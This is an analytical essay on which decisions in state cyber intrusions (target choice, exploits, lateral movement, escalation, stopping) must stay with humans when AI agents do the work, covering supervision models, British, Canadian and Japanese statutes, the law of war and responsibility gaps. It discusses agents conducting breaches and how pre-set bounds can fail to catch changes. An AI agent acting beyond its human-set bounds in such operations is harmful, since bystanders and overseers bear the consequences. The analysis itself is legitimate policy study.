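# Which decisions in a state cyber operation must stay with human operators

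## The decisions in a state intrusion and who takes them now

A state cyber operation is unauthorised access to, or interference with, computer systems by or for a government. Some operations copy information, and others produce effects, meaning they disrupt, alter, damage or disable the systems or whatever the systems control. Intelligence services, armed forces and police forces all run such operations, and some governments combine the three. Britain's National Cyber Force, created in 2020, puts staff from the Ministry of Defence, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service SIS under one command, according to the force's own account, *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023).

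Until recently, people made nearly all the decisions in a state intrusion and used software to carry them out. AI agents can now make many of these decisions too. Judging which ones should stay with a person requires knowing what the decisions are and who makes them today.

### Four kinds of operation

Spying means entering a system to copy what it holds, usually while trying to go unnoticed. The fullest public account of how the US military treats it is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine *Cyberspace Operations* (JP 3-12, 2018). The doctrine uses the term "cyberspace exploitation", which also covers gaining access, mapping networks and "positioning cyberspace capabilities to facilitate follow-on actions". The term therefore includes both copying a file and planting the means to wreck the machine later.

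The Joint Chiefs revised the 2018 text in December 2022, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) gives the title as *Joint Cyberspace Operations*. The revision is unclassified, but only holders of Defense Department access cards can read it, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023). Outsiders therefore know the American rules through the 2018 edition, and details may have changed since.

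Effects operations in peacetime interfere with systems while the states concerned are not at war. The National Cyber Force gives as examples keeping a terrorist group from publishing propaganda, hampering a state's disinformation, and cutting an adversary's communications at a critical moment. It reports that making a system work badly for a time often achieves more than shutting it down, because an adversary can quickly replace a dead system, but it keeps destructive effects as an option. It works covertly, sometimes hoping that the adversary will not recognise a cyber operation, and as a rule it never admits to one. The force does not say so, but a bystander it harms by mistake may therefore not know whom to ask to stop.

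In an armed conflict, the same technical actions come under the law of war. Which of its rules apply depends partly on whether an operation counts as an "attack", a threshold that lawyers dispute. Operations in armed conflict are probably the minority. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two officers who teach at the Netherlands Defence Academy, assume in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) that the vast majority of offensive cyber operations happen outside armed conflict.

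Police hack to gather evidence or stop a crime. Typically, a judge must issue a warrant first, and a court may examine the results afterwards. The Joint Chiefs list American statutes that separate this work from military and intelligence operations. Title 18 of the US Code makes the Justice Department responsible for pursuing criminals, while Title 10 covers the armed forces and Title 50 covers military and foreign intelligence activity. The separation is less clear elsewhere. Britain's National Cyber Force is not a police force, but it runs operations against serious crime, including child sexual abuse.

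An operator's screen would not show which of the four was under way. The Joint Chiefs sort military missions "based only on the intent or objective of the issuing authority" and disregard the actions, tools and unit involved. The same commands on the same router can serve espionage one week and preparation for sabotage the next. Whoever carries out the work, human or machine, has to learn its purpose from the order a person gave.

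Allies do not even draw the categories alike. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020) defines an offensive operation by its effects: actions that project power to create effects which achieve military objectives. For the Joint Chiefs, any mission outside friendly networks is offensive unless its purpose is to defend those networks against a threat. A military intrusion that only collects information would thus be offensive in American terms and, on the face of the definition, not in NATO's. (A standards catalogue lists NATO's 2020 edition as superseded, so the wording may have moved.)

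### Five decision points

A decision point is a moment in an operation when someone or something chooses between actions with different consequences. Five matter here, and they arise roughly in this order: choosing a target, choosing an exploit, moving to further systems, escalating effects, and stopping.

Choosing the target means picking a system to enter and the unit, person or function that the government wants to reach through it. The system and the intended target do not always match. The Joint Chiefs describe cyberspace in three layers: physical machines; a logical layer of code, data and addresses; and a "cyber-persona" layer of accounts and online identities. Several servers with separate addresses may run on one physical computer, and several people may share one account. A planner who selects an address may therefore have selected strangers who depend on the same machine. Until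 somebody acts on it, this is the easiest of the five choices to reverse, since the planner only has to remove the target from a list. Once the state has entered the system, a later correction cannot undo the intrusion.

An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw in a system to gain access or control. Choosing one means weighing the chance that it works against the chance that it malfunctions or is detected. The Joint Chiefs note that developers build each tool on assumptions about the target machine, which can be as general as the type of operating system or as specific as the hardware's exact serial number. The risk rises when intelligence cannot confirm those assumptions. That risk falls on the target system's users and also on the service itself, because using a tool may permanently reveal how it works and spoil it for later missions.

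Lateral movement, which means passing from the first system entered to others connected to it, involves people who have no part in the conflict. American doctrine calls networks that the US and its partners protect "blue", those that an adversary owns or controls "red", and everything else "gray". The Joint Chiefs use "control" to mean being able to direct a system to the exclusion of others, so a company's network stays gray even when an adversary is present on it. Gray machines have owners and are located on some state's territory, and American forces may have to move through them without that state's knowledge.

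Allies disagree about how much an intrusion matters in law. In a reservation to NATO's doctrine, Britain stated that current international law contains no specific sovereignty rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. One ally may therefore see a breach of sovereignty in a step that another considers lawful. Operators can withdraw and remove their tools, but they cannot unlearn what they saw, and the system's owner may still have to pay for an investigation.

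Escalation of effects is the passage from being inside a system to changing how it works. The Joint Chiefs distinguish four results:

- degrading a function, which planners specify as a percentage of its capacity
- disrupting it, completely but for a limited time
- destroying it, completely and irreparably
- manipulating information so that physical consequences follow while the network may look normal

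They call all four "cyberspace attack", a doctrinal label that does not settle what "attack" means in law. Effects can spread to dependent, neighbouring or larger systems through links the planner did not know about.

The doctrine also sorts effects by whether friendly forces can recall or end them. It calls those they can end "operator reversible" and treats the others as riskier. This test is useful, but it measures operators' control over how long an effect lasts, not how much harm it does. An outage that ends by itself after a day fails the test if nobody can end it sooner, while one that operators can end at will passes, although ending it doesn't make up for the time people went without the system.

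The decision to stop is easy to overlook because it can be made by default. Someone has to judge whether the operation has achieved its aim, whether it has gone wrong, and whether to leave altogether or keep a foothold. The Joint Chiefs tell planners to decide beforehand what they will measure, and normally to set start and stop times for a disruption. They also concede that a commander "never has perfect or even optimal situational awareness". Stopping too late is harder to correct than stopping too soon. A service can often resume an operation, though a changed configuration may have locked it out, but it cannot undo what happened after it should have stopped.

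Real operations repeat this sequence. Each additional system an intruder reaches is in effect a new target, often attacked with a new exploit, so approval for the first machine covers little of what happens on later ones.

### The people who decide

The authorising official is the minister, commander, judge or other office-holder whose approval an operation needs. In the United States, orders come from the President or the Secretary of Defense, and commanders then issue subordinate ones. The Joint Chiefs allow standing orders to cover most defence of the military's own networks. Actions in foreign networks need separate authority for the mission, and planners have to consider its scope, measurable objectives and rules of engagement (the limits within which the force may act). Officials at this level decide on targets and permissible effects, but probably few of them decide on exploits.

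It is harder to establish who signs off on operations in Britain. The National Cyber Force says it operates at the direction of an elected government within a robust oversight framework. BAE Systems' *NCF report* mentions ministerial approvals and judicial oversight, but a defence contractor's report is weak evidence on this point. Dan Lomas, contributing to RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*, calls the oversight and authorisation of the force's activity against foreign states "the elephant in the room".

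Analysts establish what the target is and who uses it. They don't approve operations, but a minister who signs an order against a "command server" relies on an analyst's judgment that it is one. The Joint Chiefs write that attributing activity to a particular state can be exceptionally difficult, and that an apparent threat may be a deliberate misdirection. They also want, as far as practicable, an estimate of the intelligence the state could lose by acting, since an operation may expose a source that someone else was secretly monitoring.

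The commander makes the decision with advice from a lawyer. American doctrine treats it as essential that commanders, planners and operators consult counsel during both planning and execution, so legal advice has to be available while the operation is running. Before approving an operation, the commander reviews an estimate of collateral effects, the incidental consequences for civilians and their property. The Joint Chiefs keep this estimate separate from the proportionality analysis that the law of war requires, and an operation that passes the first must still pass the second where it applies. Commanders also set the timing and tempo.

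The operator carries out the operation. The US Cyber Mission Force had 133 teams in 2023, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Doctrine assigns offensive missions to its "combat mission teams", while support teams supply analysis, language skills and tools. American forces plan centrally and generally leave execution to lower levels. In practice, this must leave the operator many decisions, including the route through a network, often the choice among approved tools, and the first judgement that something looks wrong. Nobody higher up reviews each command. People have decided everything in these operations partly because the operator was a person. An agent that replaces the operator inherits all of that discretion unless someone limits it.

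### Three ways to supervise an agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that, unlike older automation, pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own sequence of actions. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which machines found, patched and exploited flaws without supervision, but only in the file formats and classes of flaw that the rules had set. Agents built on large language models can now carry out a whole breach, from entry through lateral movement to the theft of data, and in 2025 one did most of the work in a real espionage campaign.

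People can supervise such an agent in three ways. With a person in the loop, the agent cannot take a given action until that person approves it. With a person on the loop, the agent acts while the person watches and can stop it. Under pre-set bounds, people fix limits on targets, methods, effects and time beforehand, and the agent acts within them without further supervision.

The three arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. The agent waits if the person is in the loop and goes ahead if the person is on the loop. Under pre-set bounds, the agent needs no response because the person decided earlier, perhaps days earlier, without seeing the situation the agent now faces. Human operators have always worked within bounds too, such as rules of engagement. But an operator who meets something the drafters of those rules did not foresee can telephone the commander, and an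 agent will do the equivalent only if someone has built it to.

Each term describes the supervision of one action, but an operation contains many, so "there is a human in the loop" describes an operation incompletely. In their Lieber Institute article, Pouw and Pijpers judge that people generally stay in the loop during planning, and that human oversight weakens through target selection, execution and monitoring. They give no measurements, but their assessment fits the speeds involved.

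### A fictional case

Suppose a government orders its cyber service to take offline a command server that a foreign military unit uses to direct its troops. The unit runs the server itself in a commercial hosting company's data centre. The service can reach it only through networks that the unit shares with civilian firms, including a freight company and a payroll processor. The minister approves only one result, taking the server offline for two days, and leaves the rest to the commander. Much of the law depends on whether the two states are at war, so the example covers both possibilities. In American terms, the server is red and the networks around it are gray.

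One plan for this operation could use all three forms of supervision. The agent maps the hosting company's network for a week under pre-set bounds. It may record which machines exist and how they connect, but it may not open the firms' files. When it finds what looks like the command server, it stops until an analyst and the commander confirm the identification, so a person is in the loop for the target. It then moves towards the server while an operator watches and can halt it, which puts a person on the loop. Taking the server down needs the commander's approval again. During the outage, the operator watches the freight and payroll firms for signs of trouble and can end the outage early. Otherwise, the agent restores the server at the forty-eighth hour without asking anyone.

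Every part of the plan is open to challenge, though it looks careful. The operator watching the agent move may see only an address, with nothing to show that it belongs to the payroll processor. The analyst may confirm the identification from a summary the agent wrote. The two-day limit is useful only if the commander, when approving the outage, checks that the service can end it.

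## When the law requires a person to decide

In the fictional case, a minister approves the operation, a commander approves the outage, and the agent ends the outage without asking anyone. The law may require some of those human decisions and leave the rest to the service's discretion. A reserved decision is one that law, doctrine or ethics requires an identifiable person to make, and lawyers disagree about how many the law itself reserves. The clearest legal requirements come from domestic statutes on who may authorise hacking. The law of war, the focus of most of the argument about autonomous weapons, is far less definite.

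### Three grades of requirement

Some laws name the office-holder who must make a decision. A law contains such a named-person rule if an act would be unlawful because an agent chose it, even if the agent made no errors and reached the same outcome the office-holder would have reached on the same evidence. Better technology cannot satisfy this kind of rule, so it applies until the law changes.

Other laws require an evaluative judgment before anyone acts and assign that duty to people by their role. The main example is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, which applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Compliance with such a rule depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, even if the outcome is different. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) gives the case of an attacker who reasonably expects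 five incidental civilian deaths and unpredictably causes fifteen. If five would not have been excessive, the attacker has complied with the rule. By the same logic, an attacker who never assessed the risk may have broken the rule even if nobody was hurt.

Other laws concern only the result. Canada's statute on its signals intelligence agency, for instance, forbids activities that infringe the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, whoever or whatever chose them. If a court could reach its verdict without knowing who decided or how, the law does not require a person to decide. A service may still want a person involved, because the state is responsible for the outcome either way.

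### Statutes that name the decider

Under section 102 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Secretary of State, a senior cabinet minister, may issue an intelligence service a targeted warrant for "equipment interference", the British legal term for hacking into devices and networks. The minister must consider the warrant necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for economic interests that bear on national security. The minister must also consider the conduct proportionate to its aim and be satisfied with the arrangements for handling what the service collects. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve the decision before the warrant is issued, unless the minister considers there is an urgent need to issue it.

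Section 105, *Decision to issue warrants under sections 102 to 104*, adds that the decision "must be taken personally by the Secretary of State". If the minister cannot practicably sign, a designated senior official may do so, but the warrant must state that the minister personally and expressly authorised it. A minister can therefore delegate the signature but not the decision. An agent could gather the evidence and recommend approval without breaching this rule, but it could not issue the warrant, however sound its reasoning. Section 182 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* applies the same requirement to bulk warrants, which mainly target the communications and data of people overseas. For police hacking, a chief officer decides, though a delegate may do so in urgent cases.

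The commissioner's task also assumes that a person has made the decision. The commissioner must review the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, applying the principles a court would use in judicial review, and must give written reasons for any refusal. This review checks the minister's judgment rather than deciding the matter afresh. If the minister had simply adopted an agent's recommendation, the commissioner would be reviewing conclusions that no person had reached, and it might be impossible to tell this from well-drafted papers.

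The urgent route matters more when an agent does the work. The commissioner has until the end of the third working day after the warrant is issued to approve or refuse it, and an agent could finish in that time, while a human team might barely have got in. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses and the service must stop whatever it can as soon as possible, but what it has already done under the warrant remains lawful.

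These rules, in force since 2018, require a person to authorise the hacking but leave open who carries out most of it. A bulk warrant, for example, also covers any conduct necessary to do what it expressly authorises, and that provision doesn't specify who picks the exploit or the next machine. As far as this statute goes, an agent may make those choices on the same terms as a human officer. The warrants cover interference to obtain information, so taking the server offline in the fictional case would need some other authority. For acts abroad, that authority would probably come from the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which also requires the Secretary of State's authorisation.

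Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) sets separate rules for "active" and defensive cyber operations by the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the country's signals intelligence agency. The Minister of National Defence authorises both kinds. The Minister of Foreign Affairs must also have requested or consented to the authorisation of an active operation against a foreign target, so two people must agree before CSE attacks on its own initiative. For a defensive operation, the defence minister need only consult the foreign minister. The defence minister must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the activity is reasonable and proportionate, and that other means could not reasonably achieve the objective.

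No judge takes part in authorising a cyber operation. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner reviews the minister's authorisations for foreign intelligence, but the Act gives the commissioner no role in cyber operations. An authorisation may cover whole classes of activity and last up to a year. Two ministers can therefore satisfy the rule in January for something an agent does to a particular server in November, even if neither has heard of the server. The Act has been in force since August 2019, and Parliament had not amended it by June 2026.

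The armed forces get authorisation for cyber operations differently. Rear-Admiral Carosielli told a parliamentary committee that the government or cabinet authorises these operations as part of a mission's mandate, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

The Canadian Act's prohibitions are harder to place among the three grades. In an authorised cyber operation, CSE must not cause death or bodily harm "intentionally or by criminal negligence", and must not wilfully try to obstruct, pervert or defeat the course of justice or democracy. A breach depends on a state of mind or a failure of care, so a death that nobody intended and that no gross carelessness caused would not count. Criminal courts do not attribute either to an agent, so a court would have to look at the people around it. If officials released an agent into a network that serves a hospital and nobody checked what depended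 on that network, any negligence would be theirs. The prohibitions do not specify who must decide, but they make it risky for officials to know too little about what their agent can reach.

Other limits concern what an operation is directed at. CSE may not direct its activities at Canadians or at anyone in Canada, and a related provision protects network infrastructure located there. An officer chooses a target, but it is an open question whether an agent that strays onto a Canadian machine while pursuing a foreign target has "directed" anything at it. A cautious service would exclude such machines beforehand. International law is a separate matter, and Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency told CSE to spell out how its cyber operations comply with it, CKOM reported.

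Japan's active cyber defence legislation, passed in May 2025, lets the authorities enter and disable servers that attackers are using against important Japanese systems, including servers abroad. Only specially designated police officers and, when the prime minister orders it, units of the Self-Defense Forces may do this. They need prior approval from an independent oversight commission, or must notify it afterwards if there is no time, and they must consult the foreign minister before acting against a server overseas. The powers take effect in stages, with full operation planned for 2027, so some may not yet be in force.

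The Japanese scheme specifies who carries out the operation as well as who permits it, which the other two do not. An agent cannot be a designated officer, though an officer can presumably use one as a tool. The more the agent chooses for itself, however, the harder it is to describe disabling a server as the officer's measure. Of the three laws, this one seems to leave the least room for an agent working within pre-set bounds, though no court has ruled on the point.

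### Does Article 57 need a human?

Article 57 requires armed forces to take "constant care" in military operations to spare civilians and civilian objects. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from any attack likely to cause civilian harm "excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. They must be ready to cancel the attack. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher consider most of its rules on the conduct of hostilities binding as customary law.

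Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that these provisions require an analysis but don't require a human to do it. Jensen goes through the article clause by clause and finds no legal obstacle to a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, provided it can do the analysis properly. On this view, the standard should be the best possible application of the law, even if a machine can apply it better than humans can.

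States disagree about how much human control the law of war requires. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Greece and Germany have held that it requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. Britain argued in 2019 that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable, and preferred safeguards spread over a weapon's whole life. In the same year Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, said that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be "an end in itself". Jensen infers that no prohibition can exist while states disagree so widely. As of early October 2026 the talks had produced no binding instrument, and the review conference that would consider their work was due in November. The US directive on autonomy in weapons does not fill the gap because it excludes cyberspace capabilities.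 The disagreement among states is good evidence that no separate customary rule on human control has formed, but weaker evidence of what the existing words of Article 57 mean.

Jensen also borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot flies to a target that a planning cell, including a lawyer, has already approved, but bad weather hides it. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system, and does not gather intelligence or make a legal assessment. Attacks like this are routine, so the person who releases the weapon need not make the judgment. But the example does not support removing people from the judgment, because the people in the planning cell made it.

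The drafting history is also weak evidence that the phrase "those who plan or decide" could be satisfied with no people at all, because the delegates were arguing about which people it covered. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, the Swiss delegation complained that the phrase might burden junior soldiers with responsibilities that belonged to their superiors, and several others agreed. Most delegations wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide the fate of civilians. Jensen reasonably uses this history to answer the objection that nobody is accountable for an autonomous attack, arguing that responsibility extends to the commanders who employ the system and to those who develop, review and approve it.

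The permission to let a machine decide is conditional. Jensen accepted in 2020 that the technology could not yet exercise humanlike judgment, and holds that a state may not field a system that cannot apply the rules. Much therefore depends on the legal review that states conduct before adopting a weapon. An agent that adapts in use may behave differently from the version that was reviewed, in which case Jensen would require another review. Pouw and Pijpers, in their Lieber Institute article, list as an open question whether such reviews can work for adaptive systems at all.

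The opposing reading starts from the words "feasible" and "excessive". In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) maintains that the rules require context-specific judgments by those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and that any AI in a weapon, including a cyber weapon, must leave combatants able to make them. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian gives a technical reason to agree. Terms like "excessive" are vague on purpose, to leave room for context and to let others contest a commander's decision afterwards, when the commander has to defend it. A system that learns to apply such a term needs precisely labelled examples, which almost cannot exist for a word that is meant to be vague.

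Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen cites, replies that the standard of the "reasonable military commander" is human-centred because only commanders could make these decisions when it arose, and that the law could adapt it to machines. Schmitt and Thurnher add that the law requires reasonableness, not perfection, and that people also misjudge confusing events in combat. Both replies have some force against the claim that a machine would decide badly, but neither deals with contestation. A commander who judged that a particular harm was not "excessive" can explain why, but one who left that judgement to a system can explain only why the system seemed trustworthy.

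The central question is whether deciding to use a tool that will assess each attack counts as deciding about each attack. Jensen in effect says it does, so long as the tool assesses well. The ICRC's position implies that it does not, because a person has to assess the attack in its context.

Other lawyers treat human control as one of the precautions that Article 57 may require. On this view, those who plan an attack must keep someone able to watch and intervene if that is feasible and would reduce the danger to civilians, but not otherwise. The supervision required increases with uncertainty. Software that follows fixed instructions needs less than an agent that adapts, and a planned attack on a target people have already validated needs less than an automatic counterattack against an unidentified intruder. States at the UN talks have moved in a similar direction, from "meaningful human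 control" over every attack to "context-appropriate" judgement and control.

On this third reading, acting without real-time human control is lawful only in a narrow set of cases. People must have validated the target beforehand, and its technical features must make it easy to recognise. The target must be cut off from civilian systems, its surroundings must be stable, and planners must be able to rule out civilian harm with confidence. The software must be predictable and must abort in cases of doubt. Few targets in cyberspace qualify, because military and civilian users share so much of the infrastructure. The server in the fictional case fails several of these conditions, since civilian firms share its network and its surroundings can change by the hour.

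This reading is probably the most useful of the three to a commander, because it turns a dispute about what judgment is into a factual question about whether a person's presence would help. Its obvious weakness is that a state could choose an agent too fast for anyone to follow and then argue that supervision would be useless. Schmitt and Thurnher partly answer this by applying the duty to choose the least harmful means to the choice of the autonomous system itself. If a human-controlled alternative would do less collateral damage, without lowering the chance of success or significantly endangering the operator, the law forbids the autonomous one. The exception for danger to the operator will rarely help a cyber service, because its staff work far from the target. The service would have to show that slowing down for a person would make the mission fail, which is sometimes true, for instance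 when access is about to close.

### Judgments made beforehand

Schmitt and Thurnher are often read alongside Jensen, but they keep people in the decision. They argue that machines are unlikely to be able to make the subjective assessments the law requires for the foreseeable future, and that humans will continue to make them, but earlier. People make these assessments when they program a system's limits, and again when a commander decides to send it into a particular setting. The commander remains fully responsible for the second decision, and so has to understand the limits that others built in. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote in 2013, and software can now do many things that seemed remote then, but their legal argument does not depend on machines staying incapable.

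In their example, developers might program a weapon never to attack a tank if doing so would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, after a person has judged that number generally proportionate. Military advantage depends on context, so the number must be either very cautious or adjustable. If destroying a tank would justify no civilian deaths at some point in the war, a commander whose weapon cannot be adjusted would not launch it. The system's own calculation serves as a criterion for shutting down and never replaces the legal judgment. That criterion is closer to rules of engagement than to law, and states can make it stricter than the law requires.

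This works less well in cyber operations. An agent can obey a limit such as "interrupt no more than ten civilian machines" because it can count machines. But the limit treats ten idle machines the same as ten that must run payroll for several thousand people on Friday. A person who approves that number has made a judgment about machines, while the legal judgment is about the people who depend on them. The limit can substitute for that judgment only if somebody has looked at what the machines do and chosen a number that is safe even if the agent interrupts the most critical ones.

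The judgment also becomes less reliable over time. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that as the interval since the last human input grows, so does the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the decision to use the system generally becomes less reasonable. With most weapons the interval is minutes or hours. The agent in the fictional case spends a week mapping the network before doing anything else, and in that week the hosting company could move a clinic's booking system onto the same equipment. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of international law for cyber operations, interprets "constant" care as requiring situational awareness throughout an operation, not only during preparation. Jensen, one of the experts behind it, cites its example of an operator who monitors a network while the attackers await authorisation and must report any material change to the commander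 as soon as possible.

A judgment made beforehand can therefore satisfy Article 57 under Schmitt and Thurnher's approach, and in narrow cases under the contextual one, but only while the facts behind it remain true. A person or a reliable system has to detect when they no longer are, because the network may change after the service sets the operation's bounds.

Stuxnet is the usual test case for pre-set bounds. This malware, which nobody has officially admitted making, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009. It spread and changed the centrifuges' settings without instructions from an operator, but it activated only if it found the particular Siemens software that controlled them. It was also set to expire on 24 June 2012. People had fixed the target, the effect and the end date in advance.

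Experts disagree about whether Stuxnet triggered the law of war, so nobody can say that it complied with Article 57. Several lawyers think it would probably have complied in an armed conflict, given what is publicly known. That is plausible for the damage, which the program confined to equipment its makers had singled out. Its spread was much less contained. Copies reached many computers outside Natanz, and though they did little there, the computers' owners still had to find and remove them.

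Running without a person at the controls did not by itself make Stuxnet indiscriminate. NotPetya, malware that the United States attributed to the Russian military in 2018, also spread by itself, and it wrecked the systems of companies around the world. The two differed in how carefully their makers had limited where they would do damage. Stuxnet is weaker support for using AI agents, though. It followed fixed instructions against equipment that its makers evidently knew in detail, so they could rehearse what it would do. The person who sets the bounds can predict much less about an agent that picks its own route and improvises when blocked.

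### Whether the operation is an attack

The specific duties in Article 57 apply only to attacks. Article 49 of the Protocol defines these as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence". Lawyers usually take this to mean acts reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Cyber operations often cause no physical injury or damage. States and scholars have long argued over whether losing the use of a system counts as damage, and whether data are an object.

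Pouw and Pijpers illustrate the consequences with two allies, State A and State B, which use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware finds, adapts to and exploits multiple targets in near real time without human intervention. It disables several military systems, but the effects spread into civilian ones, and the population suffers so severely that its support for the war plunges. State A considers this an attack, so it must apply all the rules on attacks, including verification, precautions and proportionality. State B considers it an ordinary military operation, like reconnaissance, and does not consider itself bound by those rules.

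State B still owes constant care, but what else binds it is debated. That debate matters to who decides because the argument for human judgment rests chiefly on the words "those who plan or decide", which do not appear in the duty of constant care. The duty requires someone to take care but does not specify who. The *Tallinn Manual* would extend it to everyone involved in an operation, and Jensen holds that an autonomous system must itself be able to exercise it, even outside an attack. These readings would require designers to build care into the system, but they do not clearly reserve any decision to a person.

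Even the duty of constant care applies only to "military operations", which the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol limits to activities that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". Mapping a network for a later strike would probably qualify, but wartime copying of files by a civilian agency for purely diplomatic purposes probably would not.

The two-day outage in the fictional case is a borderline case of an attack. Nothing breaks, the loss of the server itself hurts nobody, and the agent restores the server at the end. The rules on attacks require the commander to have a proportionality assessment, covering the freight company and the payroll processor, only if loss of function counts as damage. Pouw and Pijpers warn that this may encourage states to design operations that stay just below the threshold, using AI to get the greatest impact while escaping the rules. A reversible outage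 is more humane than destruction, but it is also the choice most likely to free a state from having to show that anyone weighed the harm.

To avoid this problem, a service can apply the rules on attacks whenever an operation might count as an attack under any serious reading of the law. This adds little work, since a commander approving an outage should already be weighing its effects on bystanders. It is harder to persuade a lawyer to recommend a constraint that the state's own legal position does not impose.

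### Below the threshold and in peacetime

Some rules of war judge conduct without regard to who decided. Jensen quotes Marco Longobardo's point that the ban on making civilians the object of attack applies equally to swords, bombers and robots. A state must also ensure that its forces respect the law, and it cannot excuse a breach by blaming software. Criminal punishment of an individual is harder, because most crimes require intent, and a commander who sent an agent in good faith may have had none. Jensen cites Laura Dickinson's proposal to rely more on administrative inquiries, sanctions and reforms, which do not require proof of a guilty mind but, like criminal punishment, come after the harm.

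If the two states in the fictional case are at peace, Article 57 does not apply. Human rights law and the general rules between states still do, including the ban on intervention and, for the governments that accept it, a rule protecting sovereignty. The rules between states mainly concern what one state did to another, so an intrusion that breaches sovereignty does so whether an officer or an agent carried it out. Human rights law requires more, because a government that interferes with private communications generally has to justify the interference as necessary and proportionate. The British warrant system assigns such judgments to a minister and a commissioner.

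Most state cyber operations probably take place in peacetime, when the main legal guarantee that a person decides anything comes from statutes that name who must decide. These statutes usually require a human decision only once, at the start. If a state has no such statute, or keeps its authorisation rules secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the law reserves any decision to a person.

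## Ethical reasons for keeping a person in the decision

There can be ethical reasons to leave a decision to a person even where the law does not require it. Most of the arguments come from the debate about weapons that kill people, but most state cyber operations copy files or interrupt services. An argument that is decisive for an air strike may therefore be weak for an operation that interrupts a service for two days.

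### Who is to blame when the agent chose

People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that this practice fails with machines that learn. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict the machine's behaviour, neither can fairly be blamed for it. Society then has to give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept situations in which no moral agent is responsible, as Veluwenkamp describes them in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022). Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He held that a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths, and that none of the programmer, the commander and the machine could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by a truly autonomous weapon.

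The law on war crimes can leave a gap in responsibility when soldiers use autonomous tools. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) compares soldiers whose autonomous tool attacks a civilian target. A soldier who knew this would happen and intended it may be guilty, and one who had no reason to doubt the tool is not. The hard case is the soldier who had reason for doubt but wasn't certain, because the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and this soldier had neither.

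Jain finds the same gap in responsibility whether someone deploys a system that acts by itself or personally acts on its analysis. The fictional operation includes both cases. The agent moves through the network by itself, but the analyst who confirms the command server relies on a summary the agent wrote. If the machine turns out to belong to the freight company, the analyst made the identification but may not have known or intended anything wrong, so requiring human approval doesn't close the gap.

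Courts can narrow the responsibility gap by inferring intent from conduct, as they do when someone stabs another person in the stomach. A court could look at what people knew about the tool's performance and what precautions they took, and conclude that any reasonable commander must have known the tool would hit civilians. This works only in extreme cases, and the accused can rebut the inference. In the remaining cases, Jain would rely on the responsibility of the warring party, which carelessness can be enough to establish.

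That solution suits open war better than covert operations. The state stays responsible when a machine acts for it, but in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) found almost no legal consequences or compensation in eleven operations that governments or researchers had attributed to states, even though the technical attribution was comparatively strong. A victim may know which state is responsible and still have nowhere to take a complaint. In peacetime, there is also no war crime to prosecute.

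Blaming someone morally requires less than convicting them, and the usual reply to Matthias is that the commander answers for deploying the agent. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two examples that support this reply. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) similarly argues, by analogy with the liability of employers and other principals, that whoever delegates a task to a hacking agent remains responsible for its foreseeable actions and cannot pass all of that responsibility to the companies that made the model or the tool.

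Blame depends heavily on what was foreseeable. Happe and colleagues imagine a tool-maker who builds in the best available safeguards. Someone then installs a more capable model that gets around them. If nobody could have anticipated this, there is little basis for blaming the tool-maker. A cyber service could face a similar problem if it updates its agent's model during the week of mapping, but it controls the update and can retest the agent first. A commander who skips that test takes a foreseeable risk, even if nobody foresaw the particular failure.

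The responsibility gap is therefore probably narrower than Matthias feared. It is limited to failures that careful people could not have anticipated, which also happen with human subordinates and ordinary software. The argument gives good reason to require that an identifiable person understand the risks and decide to use the agent. It gives much less reason to require a person to approve each step, since a commander can answer for an agent's choices much as for a subordinate's.

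### Two conditions for meaningful human control

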